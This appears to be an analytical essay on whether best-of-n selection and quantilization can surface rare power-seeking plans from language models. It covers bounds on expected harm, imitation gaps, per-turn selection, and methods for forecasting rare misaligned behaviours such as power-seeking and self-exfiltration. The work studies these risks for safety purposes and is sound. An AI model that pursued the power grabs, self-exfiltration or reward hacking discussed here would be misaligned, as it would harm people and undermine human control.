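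Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, objects that this argument depends on an unstated assumption. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals would lead an AI to similar actions, such as seeking power. Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. "Most" has no meaning here without a probability distribution over plans, and weighting plans by length is only one choice. An AI that is averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hates people.

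Turner accepts that the world determines how hard safe plans are to find. The "alignment tax" is the chance of success that a system gives up by accepting only safe plans. If no safe plan exists, any system that succeeds is dangerous. When safe plans are plentiful, the danger comes entirely from how the system chooses among plans. Turner also allows for a weaker conjecture, that training hard for success produces systems that choose dangerous plans by default, partly because such plans are so numerous.

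A commenter replied that a fact about all possibilities can still predict a particular case. In almost every arrangement of gas in two connected containers, neither side has more than 55% of the particles. This explains well why someone who closes the door between the containers won't trap more than 55% on one side, even though a device that tracked the particles could. The commenter took no firm position on whether AI plans resemble the gas. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity.

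With best-of-n, the relevant distribution is the model's own distribution over plans after selection. The dispute is then about how often the model proposes a dangerous plan and how well that plan scores.

### Selecting from human-like plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a method for limiting this kind of risk. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions people would take, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the underlying rule that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

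The same limit applies to best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, so its expected cost is at most n times that of a single draw. Sriraman and Block's remedy for reward hacking, a random draw from the top 1/M of the samples, is approximately a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The bound on expected harm depends on how severe bad plans are as well as how often they occur. If one plan in a billion would kill eight billion people, carrying out a single randomly drawn plan would kill eight people on average, and carrying out the best of 10,000 could kill up to 80,000 on average. Using the bound therefore requires knowing how likely the worst plans are before selection and how bad they would be.

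Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. They achieved better true performance than systems trained to maximise the flawed score on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of human play on only one task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, so limiting the damage from selection does not guarantee that selection helps.

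Jermyn considers how to build a quantilizer from a language model in the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The method is to prompt the model for the plan of a good and capable person, draw many answers, and return the best. A single draw is about as safe as a person and no more capable. With more draws, the model might imitate a biologist more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 draws provide only about 13 bits of selection (log₂ n). One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not based on imitation, rather than to make generative models safer.

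### A reassuring argument from repetition

Diversity collapse suggests a possible answer to Jermyn's worry:

1. The model draws its plans from a human-like distribution.
2. An extreme power grab has a small probability p per draw.
3. Post-trained outputs are near-duplicates, so n draws count for only a few.
4. Selection therefore seldom reaches such a plan.

The third step doesn't support the conclusion, because near-duplication by itself doesn't lower p or n. If a model proposes a power grab once in a billion draws, the chance that 10,000 draws include one is 1 in 100,000, however repetitive its other plans are. Similarly, the earlier model with an effective number of 1.2 outputs could still reach its rare answers. Collapse reduces the risk only if it lowers p, and the results from mathematics show that post-training can raise or lower the probability of a rare output.

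Repetition could even help an extreme plan win. In the earlier example, both models' scores average 50 points, but the best of 100 draws scores about 75 for the more varied model and 60 for the narrower one. A power grab that scores 70 would win about one time in ten when it appears among the more varied model's plans, and almost every time when it appears among the narrower model's.

The limit on best-of-n gives a bound that needs no assumption about diversity:

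expected number of extreme plans selected ≤ tasks · n · p

With p = 10⁻⁹, n = 10,000 and a million tasks, the bound is ten cases. With one draw per task, the expected number of cases would be 0.001. Keeping the bound for best of 10,000 below 0.01 would require p below 10⁻¹².

A million tasks is few for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day. Most queries don't ask for an ambitious plan or use 10,000 draws, but even best of 10 on a billion tasks gives the same bound of ten cases.

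When p differs between tasks, the formula uses its average. The number of cases can reach the bound only if the probability is spread fairly evenly across tasks. If one task in the million had a p of 0.001 and the others had a p of zero, the average would still be 10⁻⁹, but selection could produce at most one case.

### Whether the plans are human-like

Bensinger rejects the first premise, arguing that a system can predict people well without working like a person, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this worry.

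Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.1%. Training does little to correct this error because it minimizes KL(people‖model), which is only 0.001. The reverse divergence, KL(model‖people), is infinite. A selector chooses among the model's samples, so the action makes up 0.1% of its candidates on average.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is hardest to close in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave as usual until some new event occurs and then start maximising reward. If this hypothesis takes Δ more bits to describe than the ordinary one, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the ordinary one's weight, which is about a millionth when Δ is 20. Data from before the event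 can't rule it out, because both hypotheses make the same predictions up to then. More data helps only by making the remaining new events more complicated to describe, and it does so extremely slowly.

Real models only approximate this ideal imitator. As a practical check, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the base model, Mixtral-8x7B. They report that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained model exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

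A low rate among people is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in a model. Suppose people would write a particular power grab once in a trillion plans. If a model departs from human behaviour once in a million draws, and one in a thousand of those departures is that power grab, then the model's rate p is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the human rate, even though nearly every sample would still look human. Post-training on rewards can move the model further from human text.

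### A plan also has to win

The bound of ten cases assumes that the extreme plan wins every time it appears. Let u be the share of the model's plans that score lower. If the plan appears once among n draws, it beats the others with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so when it is very rare

probability of selection ≈ n · p · uⁿ⁻¹

The table compares a plan at the 99.9th percentile with one that outscores everything else the model produces.

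| Draws | Plan at the 99.9th percentile | Top-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p |
| 100 | 91p | 100p |
| 1,000 | 368p | 1,000p |
| 10,000 | 0.45p | 10,000p |

With 10,000 draws, the first plan is less likely to be selected than it was to appear in a single draw, because the draws almost always include a better one. Heavy selection therefore favours an extreme plan only if it ranks within roughly the top 1/n of the model's output.

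Whether power grabs rank that high depends on the scorer. If Bensinger is right that they work better, a scorer that measures only success may rank them first, while one that reliably recognises and rejects them would rank them last but incur Turner's alignment tax. A learned scorer may also overrate a plan that only looks effective.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a scorer can change the kinds of actions an agent takes. At each turn, the scorer, a second model, chooses the proposed action that makes the most progress. It chooses actions that do work, such as editing a file or running a test, more often than random choice would, and inspection less often. Neither kind of action is power-seeking, so this is evidence only that selection can systematically shift behaviour.

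Selecting at every turn also weakens the bound. Suppose an extreme plan needs ten particular steps in a row, and the agent proposes each with probability 1/4. A single draw produces the whole plan with a probability of about one in a million. Best of 40 whole plans raises this to at most 1 in 26,000. Best of 4 at each step also uses 40 draws, but if the selector always prefers the step the plan needs, the agent completes the plan 2% of the time. Best of 4 can raise the probability of each step by at most a factor of 4, but this limit compounds to a factor of about a million over ten steps. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

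### Estimating a very small probability

All these bounds are only as accurate as the estimate of p. To show directly with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹, a tester would need about three billion draws with no extreme plans, and would have to be able to recognise an extreme plan if one appeared.

Small tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears when a model is sampled many times. Angell and colleagues sampled five safety-trained models 10,000 times at temperature 1 on each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the increase may be error, because an automated judge classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would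 flag 63% of the requests at least once even if every answer were harmless. They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate from one prompt may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They try to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of queries from a test of 100 to 1,000.

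Their method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They assume that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n when n is large, and estimate the power from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, if one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, then −ln Q(n) falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n. At that rate, one query in 10,000 would exceed 0.2% and one in 100,000 would exceed 1.7%.

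They first tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer to each request. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method of fitting a curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

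An error of a factor of 50 in p would turn the ten expected cases into anything from 0.2 to 500.

Jones and colleagues also tested questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (an AI moving its weights or other important information elsewhere). Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality, and forecast its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action under any of them. The average error was 5 percentage points. In the more useful cases, where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, it was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

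These forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test and rely on later queries resembling the tested ones. Each depends on only ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change it considerably. The method also requires measurable elicitation probabilities. The probability of a specific text or a multiple-choice option is easy to compute, but an open-ended plan has too many possible wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 or 500 answers per query, but this provides no basis for extrapolation if the behaviour never appears in the samples.

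### Measurements of plans and evidence from other tasks

The factor-of-n limit is a theorem, so it applies to plans as well as proofs. Measurements of p for dangerous actions are scarcer. The multiple-choice tests measure stated choices, which Jones and colleagues caution may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts. *SysAdmin* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour by giving models access to a computer system and checking their actions for power-seeking. It initially classified 51 of 2,800 runs (1.82%) as power-seeking, and 40 (1.4%) remained after correction for misclassification. Power-seeking inside a test system is a much broader category than an extreme power grab, so this rate does not estimate p for the plans in Bensinger's argument.

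The other steps rely on extrapolation. The evidence that post-training makes outputs repetitive comes mainly from stories, chat requests, mathematics and code. The evidence that it makes some rare outputs rarer and others more common comes from mathematics and code. None of these studies compares the probability of an extreme plan before and after post-training, or measures how high such plans rank under the scorers developers use.

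Extrapolating from mathematics is risky because the rewards differ. A rare correct proof gets full reward, while safety training may directly penalise a power grab. Under the reweighting formula with β = 0.1, a reward 1 lower than that of the alternatives makes a plan about 22,000 times rarer relative to them. If training instead rewards only success at the task, and the power grab scores 1 higher than the alternatives, it becomes about 22,000 times more common relative to them.
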